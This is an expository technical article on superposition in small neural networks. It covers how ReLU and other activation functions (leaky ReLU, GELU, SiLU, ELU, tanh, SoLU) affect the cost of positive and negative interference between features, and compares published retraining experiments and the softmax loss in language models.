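Opposite signs cannot make this kind of sharing harmless. Absolute values are positive, so a shared neuron needs a positive output weight for each feature, and whenever one feature activates the neuron, the other feature's output rises too. In a network with only a little sharing, Elhage and colleagues found two instances of what they call asymmetric superposition, a pattern that gets around this problem.

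A neuron with input weights of 2 and −1/2 computes

A = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2)

This neuron handles positive x₁ and negative x₂. It adds A/2 to the first output and 2A to the second. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, A is 2, so the first output receives the correct value of 1, but the second receives 4 instead of 0. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, A is 0.5, so the second output receives the correct value of 1, and the first receives only 0.25 instead of 0.

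Unequal weights do not help by themselves. With input weights of a and −c, the output weights must be 1/a and 1/c for each feature to produce its own correct value. The first feature then adds a/c to the second output, and the second adds c/a to the first. Their product is always 1, so reducing one increases the other. The squared errors add up to 1 + 1 = 2 with equal weights, the smallest possible total, compared with 16 + 0.0625 = 16.0625 with the weights above.

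The network removes the large error with a second neuron, which is active when x₁ is positive and has a strong negative weight to the second output. If this neuron subtracts at least 4x₁, it cancels the interference for every positive x₁. It doesn't have to match the interference exactly, because the output ReLU sets any negative result to zero. The squared errors are now 0 and 0.0625.

### The price of inhibition

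Inhibition can do harm when both features are active. The table compares equal weights with the asymmetric pattern when the second neuron subtracts exactly 4x₁. A separate neuron handles positive values of x₂, and all biases are zero.

| x₁, x₂ | Correct outputs | Equal weights | Squared error | Asymmetric, with inhibition | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
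| 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.25, 1 | 0.0625 |
| 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1.25, 1 | 0.0625 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.75, 0 | 1.0625 |

In the last row, the second feature disappears from the output. Stronger inhibition would also remove it in the third row. If the second neuron subtracted 6x₁, the second output there would be ReLU(5 − 6) = 0 and the squared error would rise to 1.0625. Sparse features are rarely active together, so inhibiting more than necessary adds little to the average error.

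An inhibiting neuron with no other task would not save anything, since two neurons could simply handle one side of each feature without error. The pattern becomes useful when the second neuron does other work too. For example, let this neuron also handle the positive side of a third feature:

B = ReLU(x₁/4 + x₃)

The model adds B to the third output and subtracts 16B from the second. If x₁ = 1, B is 0.25, so the second output is reduced by the required 4 and the third gains a false 0.25. If x₃ = 1, the third output is correct and the second readout is −16, which ReLU changes to zero. Two neurons then handle three sides, and the squared errors over the three inputs with a single active feature total 0.125. Leaving out one of the sides would give a squared error of 1. The weight of −16 would cause large errors in a linear output layer, but here it does harm only when the second feature occurs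 together with one of the others.

Elhage and colleagues inferred the asymmetric pattern from the weights of one small network, so their experiment shows that training can produce the pattern but not how common it is. A few of the network's other weights seemed to act as small biases that apply only to some inputs.

### Later evidence on shared neurons and inhibition

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found a different way for features to share ReLU neurons. They trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features, with two features active at once on average and active strengths ranging from −1 to 1. With squared error as the loss, the network computed half the features perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it computed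 all 100 about equally well.

Each feature had positive weights of about 0.34 on a group of five to seven neurons and weights of about −0.02 on nearly all the others. Each neuron was in the groups of 10 to 12 different features. When a feature is active alone at a positive strength, its small negative weights push the neurons outside its group slightly below zero, and ReLU switches them off. A negative strength reverses the signs, so the same neurons receive a small positive input, which ReLU lets through. This may be one reason the negative weights stay so small.

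The groups overlap, so an active feature also raises the outputs of other features. The output layer has no ReLU, so interference of either sign remains. The network limits the false activity on the many absent features by making all its outputs somewhat too small, but this also underestimates the active ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rebuilt the network with three numbers, one for the weights inside the groups, one for those outside and one for the scale of the output. The rebuilt version had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with about 26 times for the best solution without sharing.

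Image classifiers also rely on inhibition. One can generate an image that both strongly excites and strongly inhibits the same feature. The feature's negative weights keep it from falsely activating on such an image, just as the inhibiting neuron prevents false activations in the absolute-value network.

It is harder to tell what a particular negative weight is for. In the first layer of an image classifier, people can learn to use the images that excite a feature to predict which images inhibit it, but they can't do this in later layers. Superposition may contribute to this difficulty, because a negative connection between two unrelated features does little harm if they rarely occur together, so training exerts little pressure to remove it.

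The toy model of interference weights by Olah and colleagues separates the connections that a task needs from those that exist only because features overlap. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses this toy model to test methods for ranking connections by importance. The test keeps the highest-ranked connections, sets the rest to zero, and measures the loss. When ranked by the paper's own method, the connections that remained gave a lower loss than the full network, so some of the removed connections had been increasing the loss. A different method was best at identifying the connections known to be important, so a ranking that gives a low loss does not necessarily show what each connection is for.

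Neurons in language models can serve far more features than those in these small networks. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a small language model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each layer, at most eight of them active at a time. Most of these neurons were easy to interpret. The paper also trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. If each sparse neuron counts as a feature, at least 75 of them must affect the dense neuron with the same sign, so harmless collisions between opposite features cannot account for most of the sharing.

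## What a negative readout costs under other activation functions

Unlike ReLU, most activation functions do not return exactly zero for a negative readout, so a negative readout for an absent feature still causes an error. The size of the error depends on the function and on how negative the readout is.

People mostly choose these functions for reasons unrelated to interference. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, describes one as a way to keep the gradient nonzero for negative inputs, and says smooth functions such as GELU work well in larger models.

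### Five functions and their errors

If an absent feature has a readout of r, its squared error is the square of the function's output at r.

Leaky ReLU returns a readout r unchanged if it is positive and a small fraction of it, often 0.01r, if it is negative. The exponential linear unit (ELU) also leaves positive readouts unchanged, but for negative ones it returns α(e^r − 1), which levels off at −α. *Fast and Accurate Deep Network Learning by Exponential Linear Units (ELUs)* (Clevert, Unterthiner and Hochreiter, 2015) proposed ELU and set α to 1 in its experiments.

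GELU and SiLU multiply the readout r by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with r. ReLU has the same form, as *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) points out, but its gate jumps from 0 to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced GELU in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. Its gate is Φ(r), the probability that a standard normal variable is below r. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) proposed SiLU in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. Its gate is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−r).

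The oldest of the five is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(r) = (e^r − e^−r)/(e^r + e^−r), which lies between −1 and 1. Kunc and Kléma (2024), in *Three Decades of Activations*, a survey of 400 such functions, note that it is centered on zero and that tanh(r) is close to r when r is near zero.

| Activation function | Output at −1 | Squared error at −1 | Squared error at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1 |
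| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| GELU | −0.16 | 0.025 | 0.71 |
| SiLU | −0.27 | 0.072 | 0.53 |
| ELU | −0.63 | 0.40 | 1 |
| tanh | −0.76 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| None (linear) | −1 | 1 | 1 |

With tanh, a negative readout produces the same size of error as a positive readout of the same size, because tanh(−r) = −tanh(r). These errors are smaller than the linear ones only because tanh compresses both positive and negative readouts.

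The lower errors of GELU and SiLU at +1 are not a real advantage, because both functions also shrink the outputs of active features. A readout of 1 gives an output of only 0.84 under GELU and 0.73 under SiLU. For an output of 1, the readout has to be 1.14 under GELU and 1.28 under SiLU. The other feature in an antipodal pair then has a readout of −1.14 or −1.28, which gives a squared error of 0.021 or 0.078.

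ELU does badly in the table, but Clevert and colleagues argue that distinct concepts are much less likely to interfere under ELU than under leaky ReLU. They consider how much an inactive unit's output varies, whereas the table shows how far that output is from zero. ELU returns almost exactly −1 for any readout far below zero, and a later layer can subtract that constant. The toy model has no later layer, so the whole −1 counts as error. Even by Clevert and colleagues' standard, ELU is better only when the readout r is below −4.6, where its slope, e^r, is less than leaky ReLU's 0.01.

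### A leaky antipodal pair

Leaky ReLU is the same as ReLU when its slope below zero is 0, and it is linear when that slope is 1, so raising the slope from 0 to 1 shows how the advantage of opposite directions disappears.

Take two mutually exclusive features on one dimension, with weights w and −w, no bias and a slope of a below zero. Let s = w² be the squared length. If one feature is active at strength x, its readout is sx and its partner's is −sx. The outputs are sx and −asx, and the correct values are x and 0. The total squared error is

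x² [(1 − s)² + a²s²]

The derivative with respect to s is zero when 1 − s = a²s, so the best squared length is

s = 1/(1 + a²)

and the remaining error is x² · a²/(1 + a²). The pair therefore loses a share a²/(1 + a²) of its squared strength. If the network drops one of two equally frequent features, it loses 1/2. It also loses 1/2 if both features point in the same direction, whatever the slope, because then no readout is ever negative.

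The table includes the expected loss at a density of 0.1. The last column is for two independent features, with the length chosen for them.

| Slope a | Best squared length, exclusive pair | Share lost, exclusive pair | Loss, exclusive pair | Loss, independent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ReLU) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 0.0007 | 0.0041 |
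| 0.25 | 0.941 | 0.059 | 0.0039 | 0.0074 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0133 | 0.0167 |
| 1 (linear) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0333 | 0.0358 |

The advantage of opposite directions shrinks smoothly as the slope increases. The share lost depends on the square of the slope, so a slope of 0.01 raises the loss of the independent pair by only 0.7%. For an exclusive pair, opposite directions are better at every slope from 0 up to 1, where the advantage vanishes. For independent features, the advantage ends a little earlier because they sometimes occur together. At a density of 0.1, sharing one direction becomes better at a slope of about 0.85, and this limit moves towards 1 as the features become rarer.

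The best length is below 1 because a slightly weaker signal also leaks less into the partner's output. The outputs of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network are too small for the same reason. When a single feature was active at a positive strength, its output was about 0.81 times the correct value. They used a fourth-power loss, so the formula above does not apply directly.

### Why a stronger push can cost less

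A more negative readout never gives a smaller error with ELU or leaky ReLU, but it can with GELU and SiLU. As the readout r falls from zero, their output drops below zero, reaches a minimum and then rises back towards zero, because the gate that multiplies r eventually shrinks faster than r grows in magnitude.

*Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives the slope of GELU as Φ(r) + rφ(r), where φ is the normal density. The slope is zero at r = −0.75, where GELU reaches its lowest output, −0.17. The lowest output of SiLU is −0.28, at r = −1.28, according to Elfwing and colleagues. The squared error on an absent feature is therefore at most 0.029 under GELU and 0.078 under SiLU, however strong the negative interference.

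| Readout | GELU | SiLU | Leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.024 | 0.036 | 0.00003 | 0.15 |
| −1 | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.0001 | 0.40 |
| −2 | 0.0021 | 0.057 | 0.0004 | 0.75 |
| −3 | 0.00002 | 0.020 | 0.0009 | 0.90 |
| −5 | Below 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0011 | 0.0025 | 0.99 |

If two active features each lower a third feature's readout by 1, the error under GELU is about a twelfth of what it would be if only one did. Under leaky ReLU, the error is four times what it would be with only one. At a readout of −3, GELU has a smaller error than leaky ReLU, and at −5, both GELU and SiLU do.

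SiLU returns 1 when a feature's readout is 1.28, which puts its antipodal partner's readout at −1.28, the bottom of SiLU's dip. A SiLU pair that reproduces full-strength features correctly therefore has the largest error a negative readout can produce on the absent partner. The squared error is still only 0.078, compared with 1 for a linear pair of length 1.

### Small readouts

Positive and negative interference produce almost the same error under GELU and SiLU when the readout is close to zero. The table shows how many times larger the squared error is for a positive readout than for a negative one of the same size.

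| Size of the readout | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 28 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 55 |

A classification of activation functions in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) helps explain these numbers. The paper singles out functions that are the sum of a straight line and an even function, which has the same value at r and −r. ReLU is r/2 + |r|/2. GELU and SiLU are also r/2 plus an even function, because their gates at r and −r add up to 1.

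The line r/2 alone would give a squared error of r²/4 for either sign of r. The even part adds to the line when r is positive and cancels some or all of it when r is negative. For ReLU, the even part is as large as the line at every r, so it cancels the line completely when r is negative. For GELU and SiLU, the even part is about 0.4r² and 0.25r² near zero. At r = 0.1 these are 0.004 and 0.0025, compared with 0.05 from the line, so nearly all the error comes from the line and is the same size for either sign.

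Wide layers are often in this range. Two random directions in 265 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.06. If 50 features with uniformly distributed strengths are active, the total interference on an absent feature is typically around 0.25. Under GELU, positive interference of that size causes only about twice as much error as negative interference, and under SiLU it causes less than twice as much.

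Whether a readout counts as small depends on the scale of the network. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that GELU turns into ReLU as the standard deviation of the normal distribution in its gate goes to zero. Making all readouts larger has the same effect, apart from the scale of the output. At readouts of 5 and −5, SiLU returns 4.97 and −0.03. A later layer that divides by 5 receives 0.993 and −0.007, close to the 1 and 0 that ReLU would give. The toy model can't scale up its readouts this way, because its outputs have to match the feature strengths directly.

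### Moving the resting point with a bias

A negative bias also restores the asymmetry by moving an absent feature's readout away from the nearly linear region. The table shows the squared error under GELU with interference of 0, −0.5 and +0.5.

| Readout without interference | No push | Push of −0.5 | Push of +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.120 |
| −0.75 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| −2 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

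With a bias of −2, the positive push causes about 40 times as much error as the negative one. But the network loses weak features, as it does in the pentagon.

Under GELU, unlike in the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues, a negative bias also causes an error when no feature is active. A bias of −0.75 adds 0.029 to the squared error for each feature on every such input. For rare features, this would usually outweigh the benefit of the bias.

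In a network with further layers, a bias can place a GELU unit at the bottom of its dip, because the next layer can subtract the constant output of −0.17. The curve is flat there, so interference of 0.1 in either direction changes the output by only about 0.002, compared with about 0.05 without the bias. This makes small interference of both signs nearly harmless, which a plain ReLU achieves only with a negative bias.

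### When later layers add the errors up

All these tables treat each output separately. A later layer often adds many outputs together, and positive and negative errors can then cancel. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) points out that ReLU prevents this cancellation by removing the negative errors, so the sum drifts upwards.

Suppose that 100 absent features each have a readout of +0.1 or −0.1, independently and with equal probability. Without an activation function, the sum of their outputs has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With ReLU, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. With GELU, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is also 0.5.

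For a layer that sums its inputs with equal weights, GELU therefore handles small interference better than ReLU, even though it passes negative errors on. Some of this gain comes with a weaker signal, because GELU also halves the outputs of weakly active features. A bias in the later layer could subtract the drift of 5 if it were constant, but the drift varies with the interference, which depends on how many features are active.

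### Functions that ignore the sign

An even activation function, such as the absolute value or the square, turns a negative readout into a positive output. The derivation for leaky ReLU also covers the absolute value, which is the case a = −1. The result depends on a only through a², so an exclusive antipodal pair has a loss of 1/2, the same as in the linear case, a = 1.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small ReLU networks to stop outputting one feature of an antipodal pair, which left that feature's output with a negative bias. They then replaced the ReLU on that output with an absolute value. In all 100 networks, the output was larger when only the opposite feature was present than when only the feature itself was.

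Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analyzed a network that squares its hidden numbers. They chose the square because it lets them calculate the best solution exactly. Unlike the toy model, this network has to produce a single number, Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. Its output is the sum of the squared hidden numbers plus a bias. The features are independent and take both signs, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1.

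If two features share a hidden number, its square is

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂

The last term is the interference. With the best bias, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σ (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ (W_i·W_j)²

where k is the average of x_i⁴ and the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. Every overlap appears squared, so its sign gives no protection.

The signed features are only one reason. Even if all strengths were positive and the lengths were correct, two active features would still cause an error of 2(W_i·W_j)x_i x_j, and the square of this error is the same whether the overlap is positive or negative.

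Sharing can still reduce the loss in this model because the interference term is zero unless both features are present. An absent feature has no separate output that could be wrong. In the toy model, however, one active feature is enough to give an absent feature a nonzero output.

Sparsity affects the loss through k. For features that are uniformly distributed around zero when active, k is 1.8/p, or 18 at a density of 0.1. The loss then weights errors in a feature's own length by 17 and squared overlaps by only 2. Scherlis and colleagues show that features share dimensions only if k is above 3, which for these features means a density below 0.6. Even then, the most important features get dimensions of their own and the least important get none. The features in between share dimensions, and at k = 18 their importances can differ by a factor of up to 8.5. Shi and colleagues stress that the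 threshold of 3 applies to this objective, not to sparse features in general.

The geometry also shows that the quadratic model's loss does not depend on the sign of the overlap between features. For features of given lengths, the loss depends only on each feature's share of the dimensions, which Scherlis and colleagues call its capacity. Four features of length 1 in a plane each have a capacity of 1/2 if they form two perpendicular antipodal pairs. Their capacities are the same if the features in each pair point in the same direction instead, or if the four features point at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. The quadratic model therefore has the same loss for all three arrangements. With zero biases and only one feature active, a ReLU model has no error in the first arrangement but has some in the other two, because they contain positive overlaps.

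### Training pressure on negative overlaps

ReLU gives a zero gradient on a negative overlap between two features that never occur together, but an activation function with a nonzero slope below zero still gives some gradient. With leaky ReLU at a slope of 0.01, this gradient always pushes the two directions towards a right angle, though at an overlap of −0.5 it is only 0.0001 times as strong as at an overlap of +0.5.

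Under GELU, training can push a negative overlap in either direction, depending on which side of the function's minimum the readout falls. If the active feature has a strength of 1, an overlap between 0 and −0.75 moves towards zero, while a more negative one becomes more negative still. Elfwing and colleagues describe SiLU's minimum, where the curve is flat, as a "soft floor" that discourages large weights.

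Weaker features produce negative readouts that don't reach the bottom of GELU's dip. As the overlap becomes more negative, the error averaged over uniformly distributed strengths grows until the overlap reaches about −1.2, so training still pushes two opposite directions of length 1 slightly towards a right angle.

Negative outputs also continue to carry information. Samanta and colleagues trained the network to suppress an output, then measured how often that output was higher on an input with the feature than on one without it. With ReLU the rate was 50%, no better than chance, because almost every output was zero. With GELU it was 85%, although the outputs were tiny.

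The push towards a right angle should not break up antipodal pairs in a full layer. Suppose two perpendicular pairs fill a plane and one feature's direction turns by 10°. Under GELU, when that feature is active alone, the average squared error it causes on its partner falls by about 0.0001. But the feature now also overlaps with both members of the other pair, which adds about 0.005 to the error.

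## Retraining the toy model with other activation functions

Several researchers have retrained the toy model with another activation function in place of ReLU. The first report was a 2022 comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. Kshitij Sachan, who had replicated the paper's phase diagrams, wrote that they looked quite different with other activation functions. Some functions seemed to produce more polysemantic neurons than others.

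Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues then published diagrams for ReLU, GELU and squaring, with six features in three or five dimensions. In the toy model, a feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a large range of densities and importances, which they attributed to antipodal pairs. But capacity doesn't depend on the sign of an overlap, so the diagrams show how much features share dimensions but not whether the overlaps are negative.

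### Six activation functions compared

Lad and Kostolansky (2023), in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, compared ReLU, GELU, SiLU, tanh, sigmoid and SoLU without changing the rest of the toy model. The sigmoid is the logistic function, which outputs values between 0 and 1. SoLU multiplies each readout by a softmax weight. The weights sum to 1 across outputs and are larger for larger readouts, so each output depends on every readout.

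The main networks had five dimensions in which to store ten features of unequal importance. With ReLU, they formed the familiar antipodal pairs on sparse data. GELU and SiLU also produced many antipodal pairs, usually with at most two features on a hidden neuron and one of the two dominating. With tanh, the networks kept the most important features at every density, much as a linear network does. With the sigmoid, overlaps appeared throughout the network once the data were even slightly sparse, and with SoLU they appeared at every density.

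Lad and Kostolansky also trained networks with two features and one dimension. At densities below 0.1, the ReLU networks stored both features at every relative importance tested, while the GELU and SiLU networks often stored only one. Lad and Kostolansky suggest that GELU and SiLU may pick up sparse signals better, which would make them the more interpretable choice for larger models.

### Twenty-six more functions

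In 2025, one researcher extended the comparison in two informal projects. In one, they reran the 2022 paper's code with 26 activation functions besides ReLU. In the other, they used a different implementation and tracked the networks during training, finding that superposition appeared only after the largest drops in loss.

Leaky ReLU, GELU and softplus were among the functions with the most superposition. Softplus, ln(1 + e^r), is a smooth function whose output is always positive. ELU and CELU, which are identical at the usual settings, showed less superposition. SELU, a stretched version of ELU whose output falls as low as −1.76, showed very little. The researcher suggested that large negative outputs prevent a function from masking interference.

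We can check this explanation by calculating the loss for each activation function when two features point in opposite directions along one dimension. The features are equally important and so rare that they are almost never active together. The biases are zero, and the feature vectors have the length that minimizes the loss for each function. The table gives the pair's loss as a percentage of the loss from storing one feature and dropping the other.

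| Activation function | Lowest output | Loss of opposite pair, relative to dropping one | Sharing in the retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0% | Extensive on sparse data |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.01 | No limit | 0.02% | Among the most |
| GELU | −0.17 | 13% | Antipodal pairs, but less than ReLU |
| SiLU | −0.28 | 28% | Similar to GELU |
| ELU | −1 | 78% | Less than GELU |
| tanh | −1 | 99% | Almost none |
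| SELU | −1.76 | 138% | Very little |

The order agrees well with the experimental results. With SELU, an opposite pair is worse than dropping a feature, and with tanh it makes almost no difference. The harm from interference depends on the size of the output at the readouts that actually occur, which is tiny for leaky ReLU even though its output has no lower limit.

### Why GELU networks may store too little

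The calculation does not explain why so many GELU networks stored only one of two rare features. When the features are equally important, storing both in opposite directions gives about an eighth of the loss from dropping one. Even if the extra feature has an importance of only 0.1 and the other has 1, storing both gives a lower loss.

The networks may have got stuck during training. Suppose a GELU network has already stored the important feature with a squared length of 1.2, close to the best value. The extra feature has importance I and a small weight c. Near zero, GELU returns about half of its input. Storing the extra feature slightly therefore reduces its own error by

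I c²/3

each time it is active. But each feature now also causes a false output for the other. Because the two features are equally frequent, these errors add

(1 + I) · 1.2c²/12 = (1 + I)c²/10

on the same scale. The weight grows only if the reduction is larger than the added error, which requires I to be above 3/7, or about 0.43.

At an importance of 0.3, for example, a network that has dropped the extra feature has over three times the loss of one that stores both features, but small training steps will not lead it to store both. With ReLU, a small weight of the opposite sign causes no false output, so the weight can grow however unimportant the feature is.

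If this is the reason, GELU networks that start with two large weights of opposite sign should keep both features much more often. Lad and Kostolansky set the starting weights with one standard method throughout and list this as a limitation, so their result may reflect how GELU networks train more than which arrangement has the lowest loss.

### Counting features by the length of their directions

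Lad and Kostolansky also stored 200 equally important features in 20 dimensions and estimated the number of dimensions per feature from the total squared length of the directions, as Elhage and colleagues had done. The estimate plateaued at 1 and at 1/2 only with ReLU. With the sigmoid and SoLU, it reached nearly 20 features per dimension on very sparse data.

The estimate of 20 features per dimension can't be a count of features, because 200 features in 20 dimensions is at most 10 per dimension. The method assumes that stored features have directions of length 1, so an estimate of 20 means that the average squared length was about 2.

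The network may still recover some features poorly. A feature whose vector has a squared length of 2 raises its own readout by 2 at full strength. That is enough to move a sigmoid's output from 0.02 to 0.12, or from 0.12 to 0.5, but not from near 0 to near 1.

The same problem affects GELU. Its antipodal pairs have a best squared length of about 1.2, so a network full of them would appear to use 0.42 dimensions per feature instead of 0.5. Lad and Kostolansky suggest that only ReLU shows plateaus because it is the only non-smooth function they tested. Different lengths could shift a plateau but would not remove it. A plateau may also be harder to see under GELU because even the first 2m features interfere slightly, so the loss jumps less when the network represents more than that. The share D_i would be a fairer measure because it does not change when all directions are scaled together.

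### Where the experiments disagree

Experiments with the sigmoid gave conflicting results. Lad and Kostolansky found overlaps everywhere. The 2025 rerun of the original code also found extensive superposition, but mostly among unimportant features, and its author suspected a bug or a rounding error. In the project that tracked training, the sigmoid produced little superposition beyond antipodal pairs.

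A sigmoid fits this task poorly. It returns 0.5 for a readout of zero and never quite reaches 0 or 1, so a network needs a strongly negative bias to output a value near 0 when a feature is absent. At a bias of −4, the output is 0.018, and interference of −0.5 or +0.5 changes it to 0.011 or 0.029. Small interference of either sign therefore does little harm, which could explain why features overlap everywhere. The sizes of the biases and weights may depend on training length and other settings, which could differ between the implementations.

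SoLU's inventors designed it to make neurons more monosemantic. In the 2025 rerun, it produced more superposition than ReLU at first but less as the data became sparser, although many small overlaps remained. In the other 2025 project, it was among the functions with the most superposition. The networks did not include the normalization step that usually follows SoLU, which may have affected the results.

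With SoLU, too, small overlaps cause little error. If a network has ten outputs, one with a readout of 2.1 and the rest at zero, the active output is almost exactly 1. If an absent feature's readout rises to 1, its output is only 0.14, and if it falls to −1, its output is −0.02. The softmax suppresses interference of both signs, although positive interference still causes about 40 times as much squared error as negative interference.

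Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. ReLU6 is a ReLU whose output cannot exceed 6. The correct outputs never exceed 1, so a trained network should behave the same with either function. The rerun of the original code found no significant difference, but in the other project ReLU6 gave little superposition. Random variation between runs could produce such a difference, and the studies report little about repeated runs. Judging superposition by eye from plots of the weights, as the studies mostly did, could also produce it.

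The 2025 projects also found that losses barely differed between activation functions, even when the amount of superposition differed greatly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because losses are small at low density even for a network that always outputs zero. In the rerun of the original code, losses were between 0.0001 and 0.001 and densities went down to 0.001. At that density, the always-zero network has an average squared error of 0.0003 per feature. A fair comparison would test the functions at the same density and measure their losses relative to this baseline. Unequal importance also narrows the gap in loss, because a network that drops features drops the least important ones.

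### Measuring the sign of the overlaps

The amount of superposition alone does not show whether training favors negative overlaps. The 2025 projects found many small overlaps in networks that used shrink functions. Two of these functions, hardshrink and softshrink, return zero for any readout between −0.5 and 0.5. They remove small interference of either sign, so features can share dimensions with little added error even though the functions treat positive and negative interference alike.

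A direct test would measure how much of the squared overlap is negative:

share = Σ min(W_i·W_j, 0)² / Σ (W_i·W_j)²

Both sums run over all pairs of different features. The share is 1 for antipodal pairs, 0.87 for a regular pentagon, and about 1/2 for random directions in many dimensions. It does not depend on the overall length of the directions, so we can compare it fairly across GELU, sigmoid and ReLU networks.

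A linear network is the baseline. Reversing one feature's direction changes the sign of all its overlaps but not their squares. If the features are independent and the biases are optimal, the network's loss doesn't change either. Its share should therefore average about 1/2 over many runs, though a single small network could be far from that.

Based on the losses calculated for negative outputs, the share should be close to 1 for ReLU and leaky ReLU if the network stores no more than 2m features. It should be near 1/2 for tanh and the shrink functions. For GELU and SiLU, it should be high in small networks where features overlap strongly. In wide layers with many small overlaps, it should be closer to 1/2 because GELU and SiLU treat small positive and negative readouts almost alike.

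Training on both independent and mutually exclusive features would help separate two effects. With mutually exclusive features, any cost of an opposite pair comes from negative outputs, but even a linear network slightly favours opposite directions. With independent features, a linear network doesn't have this bias.

A third dataset, in which features occur together three times as often as they would by chance at a density of 0.1, could distinguish the functions more sharply. On it, tanh networks should favour shared directions, as linear ones do, and have a share below 1/2, while ReLU networks should have a share above 1/2.

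The experiment would need many random starting points, because in the smallest network, with two features on one dimension, each run that stores both features gives a share of either 0 or 1. Averaging a hundred such runs would give a standard error of at most 0.05.

The experiment also has to account for the activation function's range. Lad and Kostolansky propose stretching the sigmoid so that its outputs extend slightly below 0 and above 1. A learned scale after each activation function would be more general, but a GELU network could then approximate ReLU by making all its readouts large. Training networks with and without this scale would show how much of any difference between activation functions comes from their shape.

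No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison. Elimadi came closest but used only ReLU. He scaled each feature's direction to length 1 and added up its signed overlaps with all the others. In networks trained on deliberately perturbed inputs, the total was close to −1 for the features the networks kept, which he interprets as a sign of antipodal pairs.

Arrangements other than antipodal pairs can also give a total of −1. A triangle gives −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, and a pentagon gives 2 × 0.309 − 2 × 0.809 = −1. Any set of unit vectors that sum to zero gives every feature this total, even if some of the overlaps are positive. The proposed share can distinguish a pentagon from antipodal pairs because it squares positive and negative overlaps separately.

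Experiments outside the toy model also suggest that ReLU's asymmetry affects what networks learn. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) compared networks with one hidden layer and found that tanh networks tended to organize their representations around the correct outputs, while ReLU networks kept more information about the structure of the inputs. Alleman and colleagues traced the difference to ReLU being flat on only one side, which leads its neurons to specialize in different regions of the input. Their ReLU was in the hidden layer, though, so it did not filter the final outputs as it does in the toy model.

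## Trained language models: softmax outputs, gated neurons and learned dictionaries

In the toy model, negative interference adds almost nothing to the loss because the correct output for an absent feature is zero, feature strengths are never negative, ReLU turns every negative readout into zero, and the loss penalizes positive outputs for absent features. Language models meet few of these conditions exactly. Their final outputs are scores for words instead of feature strengths, and many of their neurons can output negative numbers. Their loss creates a similar asymmetry between negative and positive interference, but in a different way.

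### Wrong answers under softmax

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its last layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token.

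Suppose there are only two tokens. The correct one has a score of 5 and the other has a score of s, so the loss is ln(1 + e^(s−5)).

| Rival's score | Loss |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 0.0067 |
| +1 | 0.0181 |

Raising the rival token's score from 0 to 1 adds 0.0114 to the loss, and lowering it from 0 to −1 removes 0.0042. Positive interference on a wrong token therefore increases the loss and negative interference reduces it, even without a ReLU. In the toy model, the correct output for an absent feature is zero, so negative interference on it at best has no effect. A wrong token's score has no target value, so lowering it always reduces the loss. Interference on the right token has the opposite effects.

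When the right token has many rivals, interference increases the loss even if it raises as many rival scores as it lowers. Suppose the right token has a score of 15 and 50,000 rivals each have a score of 0. The loss is then 0.0152. If interference raises half the rivals' scores by 1 and lowers the other half by 1, the loss increases to 0.0233. Changes of 0.1 instead of 1 would increase the original loss by only 0.5%, because the effects of small increases and decreases almost cancel.

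The asymmetry disappears when two tokens are equally plausible. If each is correct half the time and their scores are equal, raising or lowering either score by 1 increases the expected loss by 0.12. Negative interference between two tokens is therefore most useful when they are plausible in different contexts, just as opposite directions suit features that rarely occur together.

These calculations apply directly only to the final scores. False activity on a feature in an earlier layer affects the loss only to the extent that later layers pass it on to those scores.

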